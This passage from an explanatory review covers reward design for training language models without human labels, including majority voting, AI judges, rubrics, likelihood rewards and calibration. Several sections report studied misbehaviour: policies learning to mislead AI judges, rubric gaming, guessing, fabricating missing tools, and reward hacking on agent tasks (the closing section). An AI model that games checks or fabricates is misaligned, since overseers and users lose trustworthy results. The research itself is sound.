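$$\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}.$$

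Suppose that in the second set of solutions to the divisor problem, four end in 12, two in 14 and two in other numbers. The score is 0.43 for 12 and 0.33 for 14, so 12 becomes the pseudo-label. Solutions ending in 12 get a reward of 1, and those ending in 14, the original winner, still get 0.5. The method depends on correct answers staying common after the change to the model more reliably than popular mistakes do. If 14 remained ahead in the second set, the pseudo-label would still be wrong.

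Pan and colleagues train the model to check solutions as well as write them. It learns to accept solutions with the most common answer and reject those with the least common. Training skips a problem if the model rejects most of the solutions that reached the majority answer. This rule could at best remove the divisor problem from training, not change its label to 12. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at checking solutions to 500 MATH problems rose from 54.0% to 86.5%.

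Accuracy after one self-correction was on average 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with TTRL, and first-attempt accuracy was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher. When Lin and colleagues tested the method in their own setup, it beat TTRL by 3.5 points with a small Llama model, 1.0 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.4 with Qwen3-4B.

Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, gained 5.1, 3.2 and 2.1 points on the same models. It gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, which would include 12 in the divisor example. It often skips problems on which a contested vote has become one-sided. It also reduces rewards while the flip rate is high, which is odd because correct answers were most common in that phase.

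### Buying a few true labels

These remedies all depend on the model's own output. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses true answers for 20% of the problems in each batch. The team first left out the wrong pseudo-labels and found that training became stable, which confirmed that those labels cause the collapse.

The choice of problems matters a great deal. For each problem, the team compares the GRPO advantages under the true label, A, with those under the pseudo-label, Ã, and measures the distance between them:

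$$\mathrm{gap} = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2.$$

In the divisor example, the true advantages are +1.29 for the three correct solutions and −0.77 for the five wrong ones, while the pseudo-label gives +1 to the four solutions that end in 14 and −1 to the rest. The gap between these two sets of advantages is 5.33. A correct pseudo-label would give a gap of zero, and the maximum for eight solutions is 5.66, so this would be a very good problem to get a true label for.

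CARE can't calculate the gap before buying the label, so it uses two small classifiers to predict the gap from features such as the model's internal state, the length of its solutions and the spread of its answers. It trains on the bought labels and the most trustworthy pseudo-labels, and drops the other problems. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 43.6% accuracy, compared with 36.5% for TTRL and 44.6% for training with true labels throughout.

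Requesting the same number of labels at random gave 35.5%, slightly worse than requesting none. Even choosing them by the true gap gave only 39.5% when training kept all the remaining pseudo-labels, so much of CARE's advantage seems to come from dropping doubtful pseudo-labels. CARE may also have requested labels for more than 20% of the distinct problems, because the 20% limit applies to each batch and training made two passes through the data.

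The table gives average accuracy in percent for the three studies that also trained with true labels. The studies used different benchmarks, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy | Model | Majority vote | With remedy | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked answers (Ye and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |
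| Two-stage vote (Du and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| | Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |
| Bought labels (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| | Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

The two-stage vote closes nearly the whole gap for the small Llama model but only about a fifth of it for the largest Qwen model, where bought labels do much better. Masking comes close to true labels on all three models and needs few resources, which makes it the most practical of these remedies when no labels are available. The table may understate masking's benefit, because Ye and colleagues used a labelled validation set to pick the best saved version of each method that later collapsed, which a developer without labels could not do.

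### Self-made tasks with outside checks

A model can also train without human answers if something outside it determines what is correct. In Absolute Zero, published by Andrew Zhao and colleagues in 2025, one model invents programming tasks and then solves them. A Python interpreter runs the programs to produce the correct answers.

In one kind of task, the model has to predict a program's output for a given input. Even a badly written program makes a valid task, because the right answer is whatever the program returns. For the input 30, the faulty divisor counter that passed some unit tests returns 9 instead of 8, so the right answer is 9. Running the program gives that answer, whereas a vote among the model's samples could settle on 8.

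In another kind of task, the model sees a program and its output and has to find an input that produces that output. If the program correctly counts a number's divisors and the output is 12, both 60 and 72 would pass, since the interpreter only has to run the program on the proposed input. In a third kind of task, the model writes a program that fits given examples of inputs and outputs.

The model also gets a reward for inventing useful tasks. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the model's average success rate on the task, but it is zero if the model always or never solves the task. Hard but solvable tasks therefore get the highest reward, and they also give GRPO both correct and incorrect answers to learn from. Zhao and colleagues reported that a model trained this way did better on average in code and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

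Inventing tasks does not by itself bring in outside information. In R-Zero, another method that He and colleagues describe, one model writes problems and a second solves them. The second model learns from a majority vote among its own answers, so if those answers agree on a mistake, no part of the system can correct it.

He and colleagues expect outside checks to scale better because a compiler or proof checker stays just as reliable as the model improves. The checking program does stay reliable, but a model can still learn to exploit gaps in a test suite. Outside checks also need tasks that are easier to check than to solve. For example, finding a formula for an integral can be hard, while testing a proposed formula takes only a numerical calculation at a few points.

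## AI judges, rubrics and reference answers where no checker exists

No program can check whether medical advice is sound, a legal analysis is right or a long argument is coherent. Majority voting doesn't help either, because two good answers rarely have the same wording. Developers instead use an AI judge to compare whole answers or to mark each one against a rubric (a list of requirements), or they measure how probable the model's reasoning makes an existing reference answer. People no longer label each answer, but these methods still rely on human judgement through the judge's training data, the rubric or the reference answer.

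### Letting a model pick the better answer

An AI judge reads a prompt with one or two answers and returns a score or a preference. Training on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of written criteria as a training reward back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. In Constitutional AI, people write one fixed list of principles, and a model uses it to judge answers on every task.

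In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method from 2024, a single model writes the answers, judges them and learns from its own preferences. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) point out in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* that most methods of this type improve the answers but not the judge. A later version, Meta-Rewarding, also has the model compare its own judgements and uses DPO to train it on those comparisons. The model's win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. That test relies on an AI judge, so the gain doesn't show that people would prefer the new answers.

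### How far to trust a judge

Larger judges don't always agree with people more often. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on a test set with human labels. Qwen3-8B agreed with the labels 70.1% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 72.8%, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3 only 64.8%. Its own 8-billion-parameter model, trained specifically to judge, reached 76.8%. Human annotators in *TaP* agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, though on different pairs.

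Averages hide systematic errors in AI judges' verdicts. A judge may reverse its verdict when the two answers swap places, or give one answer the higher score and then prefer the other in a direct comparison. Length and formatting also influence verdicts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that judges are badly overconfident and that a single token can trigger a wrong verdict. The strongest judges generate many long critiques, which take up a large share of the compute in each training step.

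A judge can also pick the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators. When the judges picked the right answer, their critiques were still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. A judge choosing between two options can be right half the time by guessing, whereas a guess at a mathematical answer is rarely right. Some critiques may count as flawed only because they raise a different valid point from the annotator's.

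Wang and colleagues therefore gave a judge extra reward during training when its critique matched the human one, and it became more accurate than a judge trained on preference labels alone. Models were less reliable at assessing critiques without a human critique for comparison. On 49 hand-checked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed 73% correctly without the human critique and 92% with it. People who no longer label the policy's answers may therefore still have to explain their choices to help train the judge.

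A judge that agrees well with reference scores on a fixed set of answers does not necessarily train a model well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in place of human annotators to score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Some judges reasoned before giving a score and others gave it directly. The two kinds differed much less in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b after training than before.

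When judges that scored directly supplied the rewards for GRPO, the policy's reward kept rising while its score from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the policy scored highly with gpt-oss-120b too, but it did so by learning to write text that misleads AI judges, including some that had played no part in its training. A high score from a second, stronger AI judge is therefore not enough to show that a policy has improved.

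### When models judge their own kind

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies models trained against judges that have no reference answer. Such a judge rates how plausible a solution looks, and the model learns to produce wrong solutions that look plausible. Stronger judges, groups of judges and instructions to redo the calculation did not remove the problem. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before grading, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%.

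This remedy suits questions with a short answer. In the divisor example, a judge that had already worked out 12 would reject 14, but one that made the same mistake as the policy would still accept it. Committing to an answer first is much less useful for legal analysis, where two good responses may reach different conclusions.

A judge's scores can miss damage caused by training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested online DPO with several reward models and GPT-5 judges, using the same scorer to label pairs and to measure progress. With a weak reward model, the win rate over the starting model was often above 90%, while accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points. Stronger scorers did less harm. The losses also varied widely between runs, so one successful run is poor evidence that a setup is safe.

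### A worked case with 382 pairs

*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) shows how a judge's bias gets into a model. The aim was to make Chinese essays by a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model sound less machine-written. The experiment concerns style rather than reasoning, but it is small enough to trace the bias from the judge's labels to the trained model.

Each of 32 prompts asked for an essay of about 300 characters, and the model wrote eight essays per prompt. GLM-5.3-Flash judged 382 pairs of these essays twice, the second time with the order swapped and without access to its first verdict. The two verdicts agreed on 307 pairs, or 80%. Of these, 240 pairs from 24 prompts were available for training, and the 67 from the other eight prompts were held out.

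Before labelling, the judge had to pass a test on pairs with known answers. It got 16 out of 16 right, while the one human rater scored at most 75% on similar material. The test was to tell human writing from a model's, which is easier than choosing between two essays by the same model.

Qian first ran DPO on 89 pairs, which took 4.5 minutes. In 24 comparisons on the held-out prompts, the trained model won 18, lost two and tied four. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate was 83%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 94%. The median essay length fell from 237 characters to 151. With all 240 pairs and more training steps, it fell to 75, a quarter of the requested length.

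The judge had preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the agreed pairs, and DPO made this preference consistent. Using only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters did not solve the problem. Qian attributes the bias to the judge's preference for colloquial writing, which tends to be brief. Judges often have the opposite bias, as with the reward model that made chat answers longer in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, so a developer has to measure the direction of the length bias for each judge and task.

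The remedy was the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues had added to DPO. With a weight of 0.3, the term removed the improvement in style, but with a weight of 0.1, the model kept the style and wrote longer essays again. The paper gives two medians for this final model's essay length, 156 and 213 characters. The model won 77% of comparisons with the original model but did no better than the first version, which was trained on 89 pairs.

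GLM-5.3-Flash, rather than a person, chose the training pairs, and it also scored the results. The win rates therefore measure how well the essays suit that model. Qian's human ratings were too few to show whether readers agree with its scores.

### Splitting quality into items

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of specific requirements. A judge decides whether the answer y to prompt x meets each requirement, which gives c_j = 1 or 0, and each requirement has a weight w_j. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

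$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

An ordinary answer check is the special case with one item, such as "the answer is 12".

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The table scores two invented answers on three of the question's seven rubric items. Answer A recommends 150 mEq without saying why, and answer B recommends the full 780.

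| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids complications | 4 | No | No |
| Shows the calculation that gives 780 mEq | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 8/12 = 0.67 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

GRPO can use these fractions directly, and a developer using DPO could pair answer A with answer B.

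Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. They tested the models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. In the rubric runs below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than scoring each rubric item and adding up the results with fixed weights.

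| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9 |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |

The best rubric beat the plain judge score by 12 points, but showing the judge a reference answer gained almost eight points without any rubric. According to the paper, even the weakest rubric clearly beat this method, but the difference in its own table is 0.3 points. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, which favours models trained with rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the relative improvement over the plain judge score was at most 7%.

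Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics that a model derived from reference answers. Using a model to write the rubrics saves expert time, but the expertise then has to come from the reference answers, and stronger models may have written some of those in these datasets. Physicians also wrote the test's scoring criteria.

### Meeting the items and missing their purpose

GPT-4o mini is weak at marking answers against rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b to mark the rubric items. A panel of leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also marked the same answers. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of both.

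At regular intervals, the team took the items for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% without a clear upward trend. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

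Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might give credit for the second item when an answer mentions a partial correction but gives no reason for it.

A better judge limits the damage when the rubric leaves something out, but does not prevent it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge against the original model. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, comparably strong judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall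 quality fell by about one point, compared with more than two for the medical model trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

The remaining loss probably occurs because rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. In these rubrics, items such as mentioning a fact or adding a disclaimer carried about 90% of the weight, while items for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried less than 9%. After training, the policy met more of the first kind (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second. An answer could meet all three bicarbonate items, add a dangerous claim about another drug and still earn the full reward.

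AI judges also made the overall comparisons, and they may just dislike long answers. The team checked the panel against human experts only on individual items, and trained each setup only once. Still, the original model had a large lead without the rubric, and all three judges favored it.

The team also found a way to tell, without a panel, when to stop training. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. The closer this drop was to zero, the higher the panel rated the policy, with a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 within each run. The training judge's own score was not a useful signal for stopping because it usually kept rising.

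Later work tries to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of items at each training step, so the policy can't adapt to a fixed list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the items during training in response to the policy's errors, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics beforehand. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses the missing penalties most directly. It divides an answer into small units and calculates its precision P, the share of units that are both necessary and correct. It then combines P with the usual rubric score R in a weighted harmonic mean, which with equal weights is

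$$r = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An answer that meets every item but is half padding or errors would earn 0.67 instead of 1. The judge still has to identify that half, which is hardest in the fields where developers most need judges.

### Rewarding reasoning that leads to a known answer

If a good reference answer already exists, training can do without a judge. The model writes its reasoning z, then the software appends the reference answer y\* and measures the probability the model assigns to it. This resembles a confidence reward, but the answer being scored comes from outside the model, so the model can't raise its reward by assigning more probability to a different answer.

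Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive their method, VeriFree, from the ordinary outcome reward. Suppose exactly one string is correct. The average reward after reasoning z is then the probability of writing that string:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}[y=y^{*}]\big] = \pi(y^{*}\mid x,z).$$

If a correct factorisation of 60 leads the model to answer 12 in 90% of cases, a verifier gives it 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives it 0.9 every time, which removes the noise from sampling the answer. The update is

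$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi(y^{*}\mid x,z)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(y^{*}\mid x,z)\big)\Big].$$

The first gradient makes the reasoning more likely, and the second makes the reference answer more likely after it. Both have little weight when the reasoning leads to a different answer, so the model is less likely to learn to give the right answer after wrong reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test across many subjects, VeriFree raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 33.3% to 46.9%, while training with a language model as verifier gave 47.0%.

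VeriFree's reward depends on the exact wording of the reference answer because it multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times larger, although the model may only have become slightly more likely to use a particular synonym. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean instead, which rises only from 0.537 to 0.550. It also subtracts the mean probability of the reference answer without any reasoning, so an answer that was already easy to predict earns little.

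Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics. Across seven reasoning benchmarks, RLPR averaged 53.6%, against 52.6% for rule-based rewards and 52.0% for General Reasoner, which uses a trained verifier model. VeriFree, which the team reran, scored 49.4%. RLPR's lead over rule-based rewards was larger with Llama-3.1-8B (42.3% against 38.5%). Most of these benchmarks have short answers, which a model verifier can also compare with the reference.

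### Long reference answers

For a 300-token reference answer with a probability of 90% per token, the probability of the whole text is about 2 in 100 trillion. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found that rewards based on this probability taught the model nothing on long answers. The logarithm, about −32 here, remains usable:

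$$r(z) = \log\pi(y^{*}\mid x,z).$$

They tested the reward on mathematics problems with short answers, and on written proofs and general instructions with long answers. It was the only reward that worked in all these settings. For short answers, it matched or beat rewards of 1 and 0.

For long answers, however, the method only matched fine-tuning on the references without any reasoning. The model's reasoning became very short early in training and stayed short, and attempts to keep it longer made the results worse. The method could therefore learn from long references, but in these experiments it did not teach the model to use reasoning to produce them.

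In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) argue that most words in a long reference have little to do with the reasoning. In a revised paragraph of a scientific paper, for example, the grammar and general vocabulary are predictable regardless of the model's prior reasoning. They estimate that typically only 2% to 3% of tokens depend on the reasoning, so an average over all tokens hides the useful signal.

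Their method samples several lines of reasoning and looks for reference tokens whose probability differs between them. If p_ij is the probability of token j after reasoning i, and σ_j is its standard deviation across the samples, the reward is

$$r_i = \sum_{j}\frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}\;\mathrm{clip}\big(p_{ij},\lambda_{\mathrm{low}},\lambda_{\mathrm{high}}\big).$$

A larger ω gives more weight to the tokens that vary. Clipping limits the effect of tokens that are almost certain or almost impossible regardless of the reasoning.

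With this reward alone, the model sometimes stopped making changes in the paragraph revision task but kept earning high rewards. Xu and colleagues therefore added a rubric check. The frozen copy of the model writes a few yes-or-no requirements and checks the sampled answers against them, and training skips the whole group if the answers do too badly. A final filter keeps only prompts for which the reasoning makes a clear difference. This filter removed more than 80% of the data in two of the tasks below.

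The table compares these rewards with a judge that scores answers by rubric. For paper revision and medicine, the figures are win rates against the untrained model. For contracts, where the model mainly has to assign the right label, the figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Reward | Paper revision | Medicine | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 |
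| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 |
| Average probability, as in RLPR | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 |
| Judge with rubric | 55.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 |
| Weighted probability | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 |
| Weighted probability with rubric gate | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 |
| Full method, with filter | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 |

On the two open-ended tasks, the weighted probability beat the rubric judge by only 1.9 and 0.8 points, and much of the full method's lead came from the gate and the filter. Adding rubric scores to the reward, instead of using the rubric as a gate, made results worse, and the model again stopped revising.

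On financial questions with checkable answers, the full method reached 68.4% and a simple correctness reward reached 69.0%, so the method's extra components brought no benefit there.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the original references with the best of four answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The win rate fell from 63.7% to 57.4% on paper revision and from 57.6% to 55.1% in medicine. Nearly half of the gain on paper revision depended on the original authors' revisions. The smaller drop in medicine is harder to interpret because some of the original references in that dataset, which comes from Gunjal and colleagues, may not have been written by humans either. The method uses only one reference per question, so a sound argument that reaches a different conclusion receives little reward.

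## Behaviour that a correctness check does not reward

Besides correct answers, people want a model to admit when it doesn't know, to do the task instead of merely passing the test, and to refuse dangerous requests. A score of 1 or 0 for the final answer does not measure any of this. Human comparisons can, because an annotator may prefer an honest "I don't know" to a wrong answer, but preference training often fails to reward these behaviours too.

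### Why guessing always pays

Under an outcome reward, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has a probability p of answering correctly, guessing earns p on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns whenever p is above zero. In the divisor example, p is 0.375. If the solution that ended in 10 had ended in "I don't know" instead, GRPO would give it an advantage of −0.77, the same as the four solutions that ended in 14, so training would discourage saying "I don't know" as strongly as giving a wrong answer.

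A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess earns p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With c = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, so it should decline the divisor problem. But the developer has to set c in advance, and a doctor and a quiz player would want different thresholds.

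Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \big(q-\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\big)^2.$$

The subtracted part is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

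$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p - \big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big] = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², so it is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. In the divisor example, stating the true 37.5% gives an average reward of 0.14, while stating 100% gives −0.25.

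Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence can still encourage wrong answers when combined with a correctness reward. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1. RLCR still rewards answering over staying silent, since a model with probability p of being right earns p² on average, which is never negative. However, a user can ignore answers below a chosen confidence.

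Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the ordinary 0-or-1 reward. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the ordinary reward. In mathematics, it was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the ordinary reward, again with similar accuracy.

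The model trained with the ordinary reward seems to have given a confidence near 100% every time, since it got 63% of answers right and its calibration error, 0.37, equals the share it got wrong. But it had not been trained to state its confidence, so the comparison overstates RLCR's advantage. Using a second model, trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right, reduced the error to 0.07 but required running two large models.

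The paper's results only partly support its claim that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. On HotpotQA, the untrained model had a calibration error of 0.53, even worse than the model trained with the ordinary reward. On six sets of questions unlike the training data, the error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward, and 0.21 after training with RLCR.

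Preference pairs can train a model to say "I don't know", because an annotator can rank that response below a correct answer and above a wrong one. This works only if annotators notice errors, and the evaluators in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study often missed them. Annotators would probably prefer wrong answers that persuasive to an honest "I don't know" in most comparisons.

### Questions that have no answer

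Guessing is most clearly wrong when a question cannot be answered, as when the divisor problem is missing the number 60. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite competition problems so that they lacked key information or contained contradictions. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and judged about 87% of them unanswerable. The prompt for each problem told the model answering it to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

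The team trained four models on ordinary problems with PPO and a rule-based reward. All four refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems written by people to refusing 8%.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned a reward of 1. The table shows how often the models refused the same word problems and their average accuracy on five sets of answerable problems, both in percent.

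| Model | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, 10% unanswerable | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 52.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 53.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 49.4 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 33.8 | 31.8 |

Three of the models learned to refuse, which lowered their accuracy by 2.0 to 3.6 points. The small mathematics model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

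Some loss of accuracy follows from the reward itself. If the model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability u, refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p. Refusing pays when

$$u > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

This threshold is just under 5% for a problem that the model would solve 5% of the time. Training on a set in which a tenth of the problems are unanswerable therefore encourages the model to refuse hard problems that do have answers. Llama's accuracy fell to about 25% when half the training problems were unanswerable.

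Shi and colleagues also report that the habit carried over to unanswerable factual questions, where Qwen2.5-7B's refusals rose from 1% to 94%. The answerable test problems were all mathematical, so the results don't show whether the model now also refuses factual questions it could have answered.

### Inventing missing tools

Similar problems arise with agents, which are models that act by calling tools (programs for jobs such as looking up the weather or moving a file). *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested what an agent does when the tool it needs is missing. GPT-4o wrote requests that each required a particular tool from a set of 296. In one task the agent had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The only right response in both tasks was to say that the request was impossible. Another language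 model judged whether the agent had instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one, which the paper calls tool hallucination.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to use tools, with or without written reasoning before each call. They then tried two ways to repair a model trained with reasoning: instructing it not to use tools that hadn't been provided, and training it with DPO.

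| Model | Hallucination, no tool (%) | Hallucination, irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| GRPO with reasoning, then an instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| GRPO with reasoning, then DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Training with reasoning doubled the model's reward on ordinary tool tasks, but afterwards it hallucinated on nearly every impossible request. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than three points, so a general decline in that ability doesn't explain the hallucination. The hallucination rate also rose after training only on GSM8K, which involves no tools.

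Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in hallucination is associated more with reasoning than with reinforcement learning. However, the version without reasoning also learned much less about using tools, so it may have had fewer side effects simply because it learned less. Other evidence for their view is uneven. Switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised hallucination from 36.2% to 56.8% when the model was given an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% when it was given no tool, a difference of about four requests in 296.

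For DPO, the team built two kinds of pairs. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen answer said so and the rejected one made up the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen answer called it and the rejected one refused. The team included the second kind to keep the model from refusing everything. DPO reversed a little over 60% of the increase in hallucination on both tasks, but it removed nearly half of the reward gained in training (0.11 out of 0.23).

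Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but the two repairs they tried can't establish that. They did not try adding impossible requests to the reinforcement learning itself. Shi and colleagues added mathematics problems made unanswerable by missing information to theirs and lost much less, though such problems may be easier to learn from than tool use.

### Passing the check without doing the task

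Guessing exploits something the reward leaves out. In reward hacking, the model exploits a weakness in the check to earn the reward without doing the task. Verifiers that accept some wrong answers make this possible even for short answers. Agents have more opportunities because they often work in the same environment as the program that scores them.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, took illegitimate shortcuts in multi-step tasks that they could have solved honestly. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone after its initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but then learned mainly from demonstrations, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs.

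Thaman considers this gap strong evidence of a link between reinforcement learning and reward hacking, but notes that the two models differ in all of their later training. R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning and is poor at following instructions, so the gap may be due as much to the missing fine-tuning as to reinforcement learning. The two Claude models also had reinforcement learning, as part of broader training for safety and helpfulness.

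All 13 models cheated more often on harder versions of the same tasks, with the rate rising to 22.3% for R1-Zero and to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models. Better-protected test environments reduced the overall rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly stayed at about 83%. Developers can therefore reduce much of the cheating by changing how they build the check, without changing the model.

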